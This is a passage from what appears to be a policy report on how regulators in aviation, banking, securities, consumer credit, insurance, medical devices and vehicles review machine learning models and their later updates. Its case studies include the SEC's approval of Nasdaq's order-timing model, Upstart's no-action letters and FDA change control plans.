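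ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision, is the most confusing case. Its designers specified how aircraft move and how bad a collision or a needless alert would be, and a computer then calculated the advice with the best expected outcome in each situation. The result is a fixed table that engineers can inspect entry by entry, but the FAA's roadmap says the system uses risk models "developed through machine learning". Researchers have also trained neural networks to avoid collisions. They used automated proof methods to check one small network that had learned by trial and error, and found a situation in which it failed to turn away from an approaching aircraft. Such methods work best on small networks with a few numerical inputs. They are much harder to apply to camera images, partly because engineers can't define an aircraft or a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

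### Proper caution, or a standard that networks can't meet

The record could be thin because regulators are being careful with a new technology. Airline flying is already very safe, so a new system could reduce safety far more than it could improve it. Even AIA, which opposes unnecessary new rules, wants regulators to start with lower-risk uses.

A less favourable reading is that regulators are asking for evidence that can't exist. At level A, developers can't trace a network's weights to requirements, and no realistic amount of testing can replace that tracing. *DEM* (2024) found that earlier research had discussed certifying networks at levels D and C, but none had reached level A. An FAA research report from June 2026, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

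For levels C and D, caution seems the better explanation. The FAA has agreed on a method with Collins, the joint standard is nearly complete, and there is no public record of either agency rejecting a network because it was a network. For levels A and B, the critics have a point, at least for a network that has to interpret images without a backup. Designers may be able to avoid this problem by leaving the critical decision to conventional software. For example, a landing system could compare the runway positions given by its camera and by satellite navigation, and abandon the approach if they disagree. The designers would then need to show that the two sources are unlikely to be wrong in the same way at the same time.

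Delaying approval also does more harm in some aircraft than in others. An airliner has two pilots, a collision avoidance system and air traffic control. In a light aircraft, the alternative to PilotEye may be one person looking out of the window, who can easily miss a glider. A regulator that holds such a product back for years will hear more about the accidents it might have caused than about the collisions it would have prevented, because nobody will count those collisions.

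## Checking the models that banks, exchanges and insurers use

A US bank generally does not need permission to start using a credit model, so its own staff produce the evidence that the model works, and examiners judge that evidence later.

This works best when the bank itself bears the losses from the model's mistakes. A bank that underestimates defaults loses money, so it has good reason to want accurate forecasts. It has less reason to look for good borrowers whom the model wrongly rejects. If the bank's capital requirement depends on a model, the bank can gain from one that makes its loans look safer than they are. Regulators have ruled on individual models in a few areas, and in most of them the firm's interests can differ from the public's in this way.

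### How a bank checks its own credit model

Suppose a large bank trains a model on its past car loans to predict which applicants will default. From 2011 to April 2026, the main US guide to managing such a model was the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, or SR 26-2, then replaced it. The Federal Reserve issued both with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted SR 11-7 in 2017 and co-issued SR 26-2.

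The bank first enters the model in an inventory, with enough information for others to understand its risks. The inventory also helps the bank find weaknesses that several models share. If the models for car loans, mortgages and credit cards all rely on the same unemployment forecast, a bad forecast will make all three wrong at once. This was a serious problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks' models underestimated how closely losses would move together, according to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker.

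The bank then rates the model's importance, which under the 2026 guidance depends on how much business relies on the model and what the bank uses it for. A model that decides on $5 billion of car loans a year would get a high rating. One that chooses which customers receive a postcard would get a low rating, and the bank might do little more than list it and watch for changes. Because the bank assigns the rating itself and a low one saves work, an examiner has good reason to check some of the models with low ratings.

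The next step is effective challenge, the guidance's term for criticism by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get the model changed. In this case, a good reviewer would notice that the model has learned only from people who got loans. Perhaps loan officers used to refuse nearly everyone who had just started a job. The few they approved probably had something else in their favour, such as large savings, so the model may wrongly learn that a new job doesn't raise the risk of default. The reviewer could ask the bank to lend to a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, though some of those loans would go bad.

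Reviewers traditionally also ask whether a model is based on sound theory. A learned model may not be based on any economic theory. The 2026 guidance lets banks use other checks where these are more practical, such as comparing the model with others or measuring which inputs most affect its results.

After the bank starts lending, it compares the model's forecasts with outcomes. If the model forecasts that 3% of 10,000 borrowers will default within two years, the bank should expect about 300 defaults. If defaults were independent, the number would fall within about 33 of that 95% of the time, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for 360 defaults. But a recession makes many borrowers more likely to default at once, so reviewers have to work out whether the model is wrong or the economy got worse. The bank may only need to raise all the forecasts if the borrowers the model rated riskiest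 still default most often. Otherwise, it probably needs a new model.

This check is slow, and it can be falsely reassuring when the economy is doing well. It also leaves out everyone the bank refused, so the bank finds out which loans went bad but not which refused applicants would have repaid.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives refused applicants the right to know the specific reasons. With a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for each fact about the applicant, the bank can report where the person lost the most points. This is harder with a learned model that combines hundreds of facts. Suppose the model refuses someone who earns $30,000 and started work six months ago, but would approve the same person with either a $40,000 salary or three years in the job. Either fact could be the main reason, and two reasonable methods of explanation may give different answers. A reviewer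 can at least change the fact that the bank cited and see whether the score improves. If the score barely changes, the bank's explanation was misleading.

### What changed in April 2026

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | Only complex methods, and not those based on mathematical theories alone; excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules |
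| Which banks | All, in proportion to their size and complexity | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | Depends on the model and how the bank uses it |
| Who reviews it | Generally staff who neither built nor use it | People independent enough to be objective; rigour matters more than where they sit in the organization |
| Enforcement | Examiners long treated it as binding | No enforceable standard, and no criticism for departing from it |
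| Generative and agentic AI | Not addressed | Left out |

The car-loan model is still covered if the bank is large enough, because the agencies excluded only generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. But the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and its examiners' booklet on model risk, so its examiners have less written advice on models like this one.

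Banks had reasonable complaints about the old guidance. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, reports that the industry thought examiners were applying the guidance more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. Another law firm, Davis Polk, writes that examiners treated it as if it had the force of law. An annual review of the postcard model would take time that reviewers could spend on the car-loan model.

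The change in enforcement is more worrying. The agencies can still act if poor model management leads to illegal or unsafe practices. But an examiner who finds that nobody independent has reviewed the car-loan model can't criticize the bank merely for departing from the guidance. The examiner would have to argue that the missing review made the bank's lending unsafe, which is difficult before the loans have had time to default. By the time there are enough losses to tell, the bank may have been using the model for two years.

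In October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap other recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Examiners may still come to expect banks to do what the new guidance describes, whatever its legal status. American Banker points out that the 2011 document was also called guidance, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that it was a rule.

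### The case for and against leaving out generative AI

The agencies said they left out generative and agentic models because these are new and changing quickly. A decent argument for the omission is that the usual checks compare a numerical forecast with what happened, and a language model that summarizes a loan file makes no forecast. A reviewer has to judge whether the summary missed something important, and two reviewers may disagree. The American Banker article criticizes the omission overall, but it accepts that applying the old guidance rigidly to language models was slowing careful use of them.

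Although the guidance left these systems out, the agencies told banks to choose suitable controls for them through their ordinary risk management. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must still deal with the risks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have some of the tools they can use.

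However, banks got the least help with the systems they understand least. The 2011 guidance suited individual models, each with an owner and a reviewer. When several AI agents work on one process, each may rely on the previous one's output, so a mistake can spread through all of them without any owner noticing. If a bank replaces its car-loan model with one in which a language model reads bank statements and estimates the risk, the new model may fall outside the guidance even though it would be harder to check. State attorneys general have urged Congress to take the opposite approach from the agencies, as Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

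The guidance is not enforceable, so leaving generative AI out of it removed few real duties. This mainly left banks and examiners without a shared description of good practice for generative AI.

By June, supervisors were nonetheless raising AI in routine examinations (PYMNTS, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*, 2026). In September the umbrella group for state regulators published questions, document lists and risk ratings for examiners to use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). The federal agencies had promised a formal request for information on banks' use of AI but had not issued it by July, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

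In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for AI systems, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is a recent executive order's term for AI and does not mean that banks are using machines far more intelligent than people. The OCC (2026), which wrote the framework with AI assistance, advises examiners to focus on what could go wrong instead of how sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. For the more consequential systems, a bank might test whether it can suspend an agent and keep working without it, and monitor for rare but harmful errors as well as average performance. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in its summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), that the framework sets no enforceable standards.

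The framework weakens the agencies' reason for the omission. The technology was changing just as fast in November, and the OCC dealt with that by planning regular updates. The agencies could probably have done the same in April.

### The SEC's approval of a Nasdaq trading model

Stock exchanges generally need approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to change their rules. When Nasdaq decided to let a machine learning model control one type of order, the SEC had to rule on the model. The SEC approved the change in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2023).

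The Nasdaq order type suits patient investors, such as large institutions. It trades at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices, but only after a short wait, which helps investors avoid trading just before the price moves against them. Nasdaq set the wait at half a second in 2018 and cut it to 10 milliseconds in 2020. Some investors still found it too long because they missed trades while they waited. Nasdaq then proposed letting a model choose the wait for each stock.

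It trained the model by reinforcement learning in a simulation based on trading in early 2022. The simulation covered 380 of the 6,257 stocks, and those 380 accounted for about 67% of trading in this order type. Every 30 seconds the model used 142 kinds of market data to either keep the wait unchanged or change it by 0.25 or 0.5 milliseconds. The aim was to complete more orders and to reduce how far prices moved against investors after a trade.

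In the simulation, the completion rate rose by 20.3% and adverse price movements fell by 11.4%. Nasdaq added these figures and reported a combined improvement of 31.7%, which has no clear meaning because the two figures measure different things.

The SEC saw a technical paper, definitions of all 142 kinds of data the model used, estimates of how each affected the model's decisions, and tests of whether some trading firms gained more than others. It did not report running the model or repeating the simulation. It acknowledged that the model's complete details were "for most intents and purposes, not readily intelligible" and that nobody could predict exactly how long a wait the model would choose.

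The SEC approved it anyway, largely because Nasdaq had put fixed limits on the model. Whatever the model learns, the wait must stay between 0.25 and 2.5 milliseconds in normal conditions. If a stock's price becomes unusually unstable, a separate rule raises the wait to 12 milliseconds. Fixed limits like these are a good way to approve a model that nobody can interpret, but they only work where a regulator can express safety as a range of numbers. A car, for example, could hit a cyclist without exceeding a limit on how far it can turn its wheel.

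Even here, the limits control how long orders wait but don't directly limit harm to investors. Every wait in the normal range is shorter than the old 10 milliseconds, so the limits alone can't show that investors are as well protected as before. The evidence that they are comes from Nasdaq's simulation, which used past trading and so could not test how other traders would react to the new system. This gap is easier to accept because investors can choose other order types, and this one accounted for only about 0.12% of the value of US stock trading in July 2023.

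Public comments also led Nasdaq to provide more evidence. Nasdaq at first disclosed only some of the 142 kinds of data and released the full list after two commenters objected. One of them, R.T. Leuchtkafer, later noticed that Nasdaq's test for bias covered only the firms responsible for 95% of the activity. Nasdaq then tested the other firms and found that their results varied more, but none would have had a lower completion rate.

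Leuchtkafer also argued that a model that could treat identical orders differently from week to week was exercising judgement, which brokers do but exchanges may not. The SEC disagreed because the procedure, including the terms on which Nasdaq may retrain the model, is fixed in advance. The whole process took less than nine months.

### The consumer bureau's letters to Upstart

Upstart runs an online platform that banks and other lenders use to approve and price personal loans. In its application for a second letter, Upstart (2020) describes a model with more than 800 variables, trained on over 9 million repayment events. The variables include education and work history, which may predict repayment but can also correlate closely with race or age. A lender that uses them could therefore break the law against credit discrimination without asking for an applicant's race.

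The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gave Upstart a no-action letter, a form of enforcement discretion, without ruling on whether the model was legal. In the first letter, the CFPB (2017) wrote that its staff had no present intention to recommend action against Upstart under that law. The staff relied on Upstart's description of the model and said they did not necessarily agree with the company's analysis.

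In return, Upstart had to compare its model with a hypothetical traditional one that used ordinary credit data and no machine learning. The bureau published the main results in 2019, in the CFPB's *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*:

- Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower.
- Approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every race, ethnicity and sex group that Upstart tested.
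- Applicants with slightly weak credit scores, from 620 to 660, were approved about twice as often.
- Approvals rose by 32% for people under 25 and by 13% for those earning less than $50,000.

These gains are large if accurate, but the bureau said it had not repeated the analyses. Upstart also built the traditional model, using an approximation of credit scores and a few other facts, such as income and debt. A real competitor might have a better model, so part of the 27% could reflect a weak comparison. Upstart also claims to approve many more applicants than three large banks would at the same loss rate, but it based this on its own replicas of the banks' models. The results combine the effects of extra data and machine learning, so they don't show how much machine learning contributed.

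The results on fairness are even harder to interpret. If the traditional model approves 40% of one group and 20% of another, and approvals rise by 27% in both groups, the rates become about 51% and 25%. More people in each group get loans, but the first group is still twice as likely to be approved. The bureau reported that Upstart's tests found no disparities requiring further analysis under the company's compliance plan. The plan is confidential, so outsiders don't know how large a disparity would have to be to require further analysis.

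The second letter gave both Upstart and the bureau more than the first. The CFPB (2020) promised not to bring discrimination cases over the model for three years, although the letter ended early at Upstart's request. Upstart agreed to provide technical reports, test accuracy and approval rates by group, and look for less discriminatory alternatives. The bureau also got access to the code Upstart used for this work, which may not include the code of the lending model itself. The public letter does not commit the bureau to any tests of its own. With the loan data and the right code, a few analysts could probably have repeated the main comparison.

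### Banks' capital models and insurers' prices

European supervisors must approve a model before a bank can use it to calculate how much capital it needs. Capital is the money from shareholders that absorbs losses. A bank can use a standard formula or ask permission to use its own estimates of how often borrowers default and how much it then loses. Requiring permission makes sense because the bank benefits from low estimates. Suppose a bank has €10 billion of mortgages and must hold capital equal to 8% of their risk-weighted value. If its model lowers the average risk weight from 20% to 15%, the requirement falls from €160 million to €120 million.

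Supervisors examine the bank's data, documents and validation reports, and can send inspectors to question the people who built the model. They can also compare its estimates with those of other banks that have similar borrowers. But supervisors mostly depend on the bank's own loan records, and no inspection can show how the model will perform in a kind of crisis those records don't cover. A bank that has seen few mortgage defaults in 20 years may have safe customers or may have been lucky. Supervisors can require cautious estimates to allow for this. The bank also needs permission to make major changes to the model. US capital rules for the largest banks require validation of their models too, as the Federal Reserve noted in 2011.

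US states review insurers' pricing models for a similar reason, since customers bear the cost of unfair prices. In many states, car and home insurers must file their prices with supporting evidence, and in some they must wait for approval before using them. State laws usually require that prices not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory.

Traditional insurance pricing models are fairly easy to check because each fact about a customer multiplies the price by a set amount. If a young driver pays 1.3 times the base price and a sports car costs 1.2 times as much to insure, a young driver with a sports car pays 1.56 times the base price. The reviewer can ask for evidence for each multiplier. A learned model may have no fixed multipliers, because the effect of the car can depend on the driver's age, address and mileage at once. The insurer can provide charts of average effects, but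 these may hide a small group of customers whose price jumps for no good reason.

State reviewers generally work from what the insurer files and do not rebuild the model from individual customers' records. They could still send the insurer profiles of a few thousand invented customers, some identical except for one fact, and ask for a price for each. This would reveal many unexplained jumps in price without requiring the insurer to hand over its model.

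## Handling changes to an approved model

Makers of machine learning products usually want to change them soon after approval. They may have collected more data, customers may want the product to work with new equipment, or drift may have made the model less accurate. But the regulator judged evidence about the old version, and the new one could be worse.

A regulator's simplest option is to freeze the model, so that the maker can sell only the reviewed version. It can also review each significant change, sort changes by size and review only the large ones, or approve in advance a plan that lists future changes and the tests each must pass.

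A frozen model can't get worse through a bad update, but its known mistakes remain and drift may add more. Aviation regulators prefer locked models but still let a designer apply for approval of a new version. Reviewing each change is slow. The FDA took 85 days to clear UpDoc, the insulin app. At that speed, a maker that retrained its model every month would have two more versions ready before the agency ruled on the first.

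Sorting changes by size works well for ordinary software, because engineers can see which lines of code they changed and what those lines do. But retraining a model can change every parameter slightly, and nobody can tell from the parameters which patients will get a different result, so the regulator needs a measure of how much the model's behaviour has changed.

### How a predetermined change control plan works

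In an April 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed approving changes in advance, and Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022. If the FDA has authorized a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) for a device, the maker needs no new submission for a change that follows the plan. The FDA published its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024), in December 2024 and reissued it under the same title in August 2025 (FDA, 2025).

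The guidance calls for three parts. For example, the maker of the pneumonia model might want to retrain it on X-rays from two new brands of scanner.

- The description of modifications would name this change, give the reason for it and state how well the new version should perform.
- The modification protocol would explain where the new images come from, how experts decide which ones show pneumonia, how the maker keeps test images away from its developers, what score the new version needs and how hospitals will hear about it.
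- The impact assessment would weigh the benefits and risks of the change, both alone and combined with the other changes in the plan.

If the new version misses its required score, the maker should record the failure and leave that change out. It may repeat the test only if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan. A maker that departs from its plan generally needs a new submission before releasing the change. If it releases the change without one, the FDA can seek to seize the product or get a court order against the maker.

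Under a plan, the FDA reviews the test method but normally doesn't see the results before the new version reaches patients. The agency has its own evidence that makers' tests need checking. In April 2026 it refused a petition from Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, to exempt several types of product from 510(k) review. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the FDA had put every submission for one type of product on hold over several years. The reasons in each case included problems with the performance tests or their results, even though many of the makers already had an authorized product.

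The FDA also rejected the argument that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software worse. On a screening mammogram, it may take a biopsy to learn whether the software's flag was right. The agency suggested that makers use PCCPs instead, which makes sense because reviewers can correct a bad test method when they review the plan. But makers who submit poor tests to the FDA may not do better under a PCCP, when the agency won't read the results.

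### What stays outside a plan

A plan can cover retraining on new data, compatibility with new equipment, a few new inputs such as age, and some improvements for a subgroup of the existing patients. It can't change the device's intended use, and the FDA thinks most changes to the stated patients or conditions are too hard to judge in advance. The guidance gives hypothetical examples, including these:

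| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity kept within a set margin | Predicting instability before it starts |
| Software that helps doctors assess skin lesions | Working on two more smartphones that meet the plan's camera requirements | Using a heat-sensing camera; a version for patients |
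| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for a subgroup of patients at particular sites | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity; more X-ray machines | Also finding collapsed lungs |

In the first example, the maker finds after retraining that its monitor can also predict instability. This could benefit patients, but the plan includes no test of predictions, so nobody has agreed on what would count as good enough. The ventilator example is more than a technicality, even though the change itself was in the plan, because the test method is the main thing the FDA reviewed. A maker that could choose a new reference standard later might choose an easier one.

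The FDA will also consider plans for models that update themselves, and suggests that makers limit the range of these updates. *AEGIS*, a paper on overseeing medical AI after sale, describes models now on the market as generally locked.

### Caption Health's two plans

The first product here, Caption Guidance, predates the law. It helps nurses and other staff take ultrasound images of the heart by giving instructions for moving the probe. The FDA authorized it through De Novo in February 2020, with a plan for later changes. The rules for this type of device, as reproduced in Innolitics' *Caption Guidance*, require a protocol that identifies which future changes could significantly affect safety and gives the tests and pass criteria for changes within its scope. The FDA (2025) published the official order more than five years after authorizing the product.

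The company revised the plan in September 2020 and again in January 2025, and each time it needed a new 510(k) clearance. The later review took 110 days, although the company was asking only to change the plan. According to the summary published by the FDA (2025), the current plan covers:

- retraining or modifying the core algorithms
- guidance for additional views of the heart
- technical adjustments, such as new thresholds
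- new kinds of instruction, for example on the patient's breathing
- more ultrasound machines and screen sizes, and changes to the user interface.

The 2025 revision also added two tests. One checks how well the intended users, including people without ultrasound expertise, perform with a modified version. The other checks whether changes to the screen interfere with critical tasks.

The first of these should probably have been included from the start. In the original trial, eight nurses scanned 30 patients each. Cardiologists judged 93% of the nurses' clips good enough for diagnosis in the easiest of the ten views, but only 59% in the hardest. The earlier plan let the company add further views, but a test without novices would not show whether nurses could obtain them. The summary doesn't report whether the company added any views in those years.

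Caption's second product estimates ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. The FDA had already cleared the software, and the company went through De Novo only to add a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). In June 2026 the FDA published a final order for the resulting device type, whose name refers to the PCCP (FDA, 2026).

This file shows how loose a plan's limits can be. In the original test, the software's typical error compared with experts was 7.2 percentage points. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software* gives a limit of 9.2 points for later versions that combine several views. If errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, about 4% of estimates would be off by more than 15 points with a typical error of 7.2, and about 10% with a typical error of 9.2. The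 software was also more than 96% sensitive at picking out suitable clips, while the minimum for later versions is 80%.

The company had to meet the same limits originally, so reusing them makes some sense. But an updated version could pass and still be noticeably worse than the one doctors had got used to. The summary lists only the key criteria, and the full plan may include a direct comparison with the old version.

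### UpDoc's plan and the missing language model

UpDoc's conversational software collects readings and symptoms from patients, and a fixed formula then calculates the insulin dose. Its plan covers the formula's surroundings in some detail. The FDA decision summary announces six categories of change but lists five:

- default values and clinical definitions, such as the maximum dose that a clinician can set and which symptoms suggest low blood sugar
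- new insulin products
- extra dosing features, such as adjustments for meals
- the user interface, including Spanish and Mandarin
- new ways to enter data, such as a link to Apple's health software.

Every change must leave the basic dosing logic unchanged and pass 100% of the automated tests. These requirements work well for a calculator but less well for a language model, which will probably make some mistakes on any large set of recorded conversations. The company could reach 100% by using a short test, but that would provide little evidence about rare errors.

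None of the categories mentions replacing or updating the language model. If a change falls outside the plan, the company decides whether it could significantly affect safety, and applies to the FDA only if it could. A new model that gets one spoken reading in 500 wrong, instead of one in 5,000, would be a significant change, but the company would need to test it on a lot of recorded speech to detect the difference.

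Some listed changes could also affect the app's conversations with patients. Adding Mandarin looks like a minor change if the company only translates the buttons, but if patients can also speak Mandarin to the app, the company needs to test whether the app understands them. The summary mentions only "patient instructions and app UI", so the plan may not extend to speech.

### How many cases a test needs

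Suppose the pneumonia model has a sensitivity of 90%, and its plan forbids any update that loses more than 2 percentage points. The maker tests a new version on 500 X-rays that show pneumonia, and the software finds 450. The 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus:

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) = 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points

The new version's true sensitivity could therefore be as low as 87.4%, so the test can't rule out a loss of more than 2 points, even though both versions scored the same. The old version's 90% is also an estimate, which adds uncertainty. If the maker tested the two versions on separate sets of patients, each set would need about 3,500 diseased cases for an equally good update to have an 80% chance of passing.

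A paired test, in which both versions read the same X-rays, needs far fewer cases. Cases that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference between the versions. If the versions disagree on 10 of the 500 cases, and each is right on five of them, the confidence interval for the difference is about plus or minus 1.2 points, which rules out a 2-point loss. If they disagree on 50, split evenly, the interval is about plus or minus 2.8 points, which doesn't rule out that loss, so the maker needs more cases. Paired tests therefore work best for modest updates, where the two versions rarely disagree.

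Even 500 cases can be hard to get. If 2% of a hospital's X-rays show pneumonia, the maker has to collect about 25,000 images to find 500 that do.

### An update tested on the original patients

IMVARIA's Fibresolve reads chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. Its second version, developed under a PCCP, adds another neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the 300 patients from the first version's main study, 83 of whom had the disease.

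The new version found 37 of the 83 diseased patients, and the old one found 34. The new version's sensitivity was 3.6 points higher, with an interval from 1.2 points lower to 9.1 points higher. The plan allowed a loss of up to 10 points, so the update passed. If each version had been tested on a separate group of 83 diseased patients, the same results would have passed only narrowly, and an update with the same sensitivity as the old version would have failed.

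A 10-point margin is generous for a product that starts at 41% sensitivity. A version that found only 26 of the 83 patients, eight fewer than the old one, would be just within the margin. The company also had to show that sensitivity was above 30%, which is a low minimum. Much stricter requirements would have been hard to set with only 83 diseased patients.

The evidence shows that the update is unlikely to be much worse than the old version, but not that it is better. On thin-slice scans, the type the company intends the software for, the new version found 23 of 40 patients and the old one found 22.

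### Small losses and reused tests

If a plan compares each update only with the previous version, the product can get worse step by step, as can happen through a chain of predicates. The FDA guidance therefore recommends comparing a new version with both the original and the latest one. IMVARIA's previous version was also the original, so it made the more important comparison, the one with the original.

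As another safeguard, the 2022 law requires a competitor that uses an updated product as its predicate to compare its device with the version the FDA reviewed, before any changes were made under the plan. Once the FDA has cleared the updated version in a later submission, that version can also serve as a predicate, but the FDA doesn't intend to reassess the changes made under the plan when it reviews that submission.

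Reusing test patients can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose a company retrains the pneumonia model ten times, tests every version on the same 500 diseased cases and releases the one with the best score. If all ten have a true sensitivity of 90% and make independent mistakes, the best will score about 92% on average. The company would report a 2-point improvement that came entirely from luck. Versions of one model tend to make many of the same mistakes, so the exaggeration would usually be smaller. But developers can also learn from a reused test set which cases to work on, even if they never train on it.

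IMVARIA trained its new version on other patients, which prevents the most obvious form of this problem. Caption's plan for its ejection fraction software goes further by requiring a minimum share of new test data and limiting how often the company can reuse a test set, though the public summary gives neither number. The best solution is to run both versions on new patients, which keeps the advantages of a paired test without reusing old data.

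### Why so few devices have plans

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found such plans for only 43 of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Of the 43, 72% publicly reported all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the test protocol, the impact assessment and a plan for notifying users. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the researchers' view that "unidentified barriers" remain.

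The exact number of devices with plans is uncertain. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024 alone, a much higher share. Mistakes in the FDA's records may explain some of the difference. The FDA database lists Caption's January 2025 clearance as having no plan, although the company had applied for that clearance specifically to update its plan. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review that runs to April 2026, resolved conflicts between the database and the summaries for 9 of the 34 radiology devices with plans.

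This is partly because the final guidance appeared only in December 2024. The FDA cleared 22 of those 34 devices in 2025. But it cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices that year, according to Carey, so the share with plans was still no more than about 9%.

A bigger reason is probably that the changes that bring in new customers generally need a new submission anyway. A radiology company earns more by detecting another disease than by raising sensitivity from 93% to 94%, and it can include its retrained model in the submission for the new disease. Many minor changes never needed FDA permission, so a plan saves no time on those either.

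A company also has to work on a plan before it knows whether it will need one. It has to design tests for versions that don't exist yet, and make another submission if it wants to change the plan later. If reviewers find problems with the plan that the company can't resolve, the FDA may authorize the device once the company withdraws the plan. A company that is eager to start selling may withdraw it, and its device would then count as a device without a plan.

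Dabek and colleagues call the low use of plans a possible missed opportunity. That is true for products that would benefit from frequent retraining, but a maker that expects one significant update every three years may reasonably prefer to apply for approval when the update is ready. A better measure would be the number of improvements that review is delaying for patients, but nobody seems to have counted them.

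Products without AI can also have plans. The review found 170 devices of all kinds with plans, and the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists final guidance on plans for medical devices in general.

The FDA suggests that makers explain what will prompt them to retrain, such as a certain amount of new data or a measured change in the patients. The review found no such triggers for drift in the public summaries of the 34 radiology devices. Hospitals can therefore learn from the summaries what the maker is allowed to change, but not how bad performance must get before the maker acts.

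### Sorting changes by size: bank capital models

European bank supervisors sort changes to capital models partly by how far they lower the bank's capital requirement. Under EU rules from 2014, a change to a credit risk model generally needs approval if it cuts the risk-weighted value of the loans it covers by 15% or more, or the risk-weighted value of all the bank's loans by 1.5% or more. If a change falls below both thresholds but still cuts the risk-weighted value of the covered loans by at least 5%, the bank must notify its supervisor two months ahead. The bank can report most smaller changes afterwards. Some changes, such as a new definition of default, need approval whatever their effect.

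If a bank's mortgages have an average risk weight of 20%, a new model that lowered the average to 17% would need approval, while one that lowered it to 19% would need only advance notice. A rule based on the change in risk weight is easier to apply than one based on how much of the model has changed, because the bank can run the old and new models on its current loans and compare the results.

The weakness is that a change can have a small effect on today's loans and still be harmful. Two models may give nearly the same total now but very different estimates in a housing crash. Small changes can also add up. Nine successive cuts of 4.9% would lower the risk-weighted value by 36% without any one of them reaching the threshold for advance notice. The rules forbid banks from splitting one large change into several small ones, but a supervisor may struggle to tell a split change from a series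 of genuine improvements.

### Checking the update process: vehicles

Carmakers often send software updates to cars that people already own. UN Regulation 156, which has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024, requires the maker to have a system for managing these updates. The approval authority audits the system and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The maker must record which software each vehicle has, check that an update is compatible with it, and tell owners what the update changes. If installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or go into a safe state.

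For each update, the vehicle maker checks whether it affects anything the authority approved. If an update changes how the brakes behave, the maker has to report it to the authority, which decides whether to extend the approval or require a new one. If it only changes the music menu, the maker can record its reasoning and release the update.

This division makes sense for software with separate parts, but it is harder to apply to a neural network that determines the car's whole path, as in Tesla's system. Retraining the network to handle roundabouts could also change how the car responds to cyclists. The regulation ensures that the maker knows which version is in each car and can install it safely, but it sets no test of whether the new version drives as well as the old one. The maker is also the first to judge whether the authority needs to see the update, which gives it a reason to treat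 a borderline change as minor.

### Nasdaq's limits and Upstart's exit

Nasdaq's trading model has something close to a PCCP. The SEC approved the terms for retraining along with the model, so Nasdaq can produce new versions without a separate decision on each. Every version must keep to fixed limits on how long an order waits. These limits are stronger than a test before release because they apply to the model's output at all times. No version can make an order wait a full second, whereas a retrained pneumonia model could pass its test and still fail at a hospital with unusual patients. Nasdaq would generally have to go back to the SEC to change the limits.

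Upstart had no such arrangement for major changes. In spring 2022 it told the consumer bureau that it wanted to add many variables to its lending model. The bureau wanted time to review them. Upstart asked to end its no-action letter so it could change the model without waiting, and the bureau ended the letter that June, about a year and a half early.

Both sides had a reasonable case. Inflation and interest rates were rising quickly, and a lender that keeps using an outdated model can lose a lot of money. But new variables could also create new forms of discrimination, the risk the letter dealt with. An agreed test could have helped. For example, the letter could have let Upstart add variables if approval rates by race and sex stayed within set limits, with the bureau checking the results afterwards.

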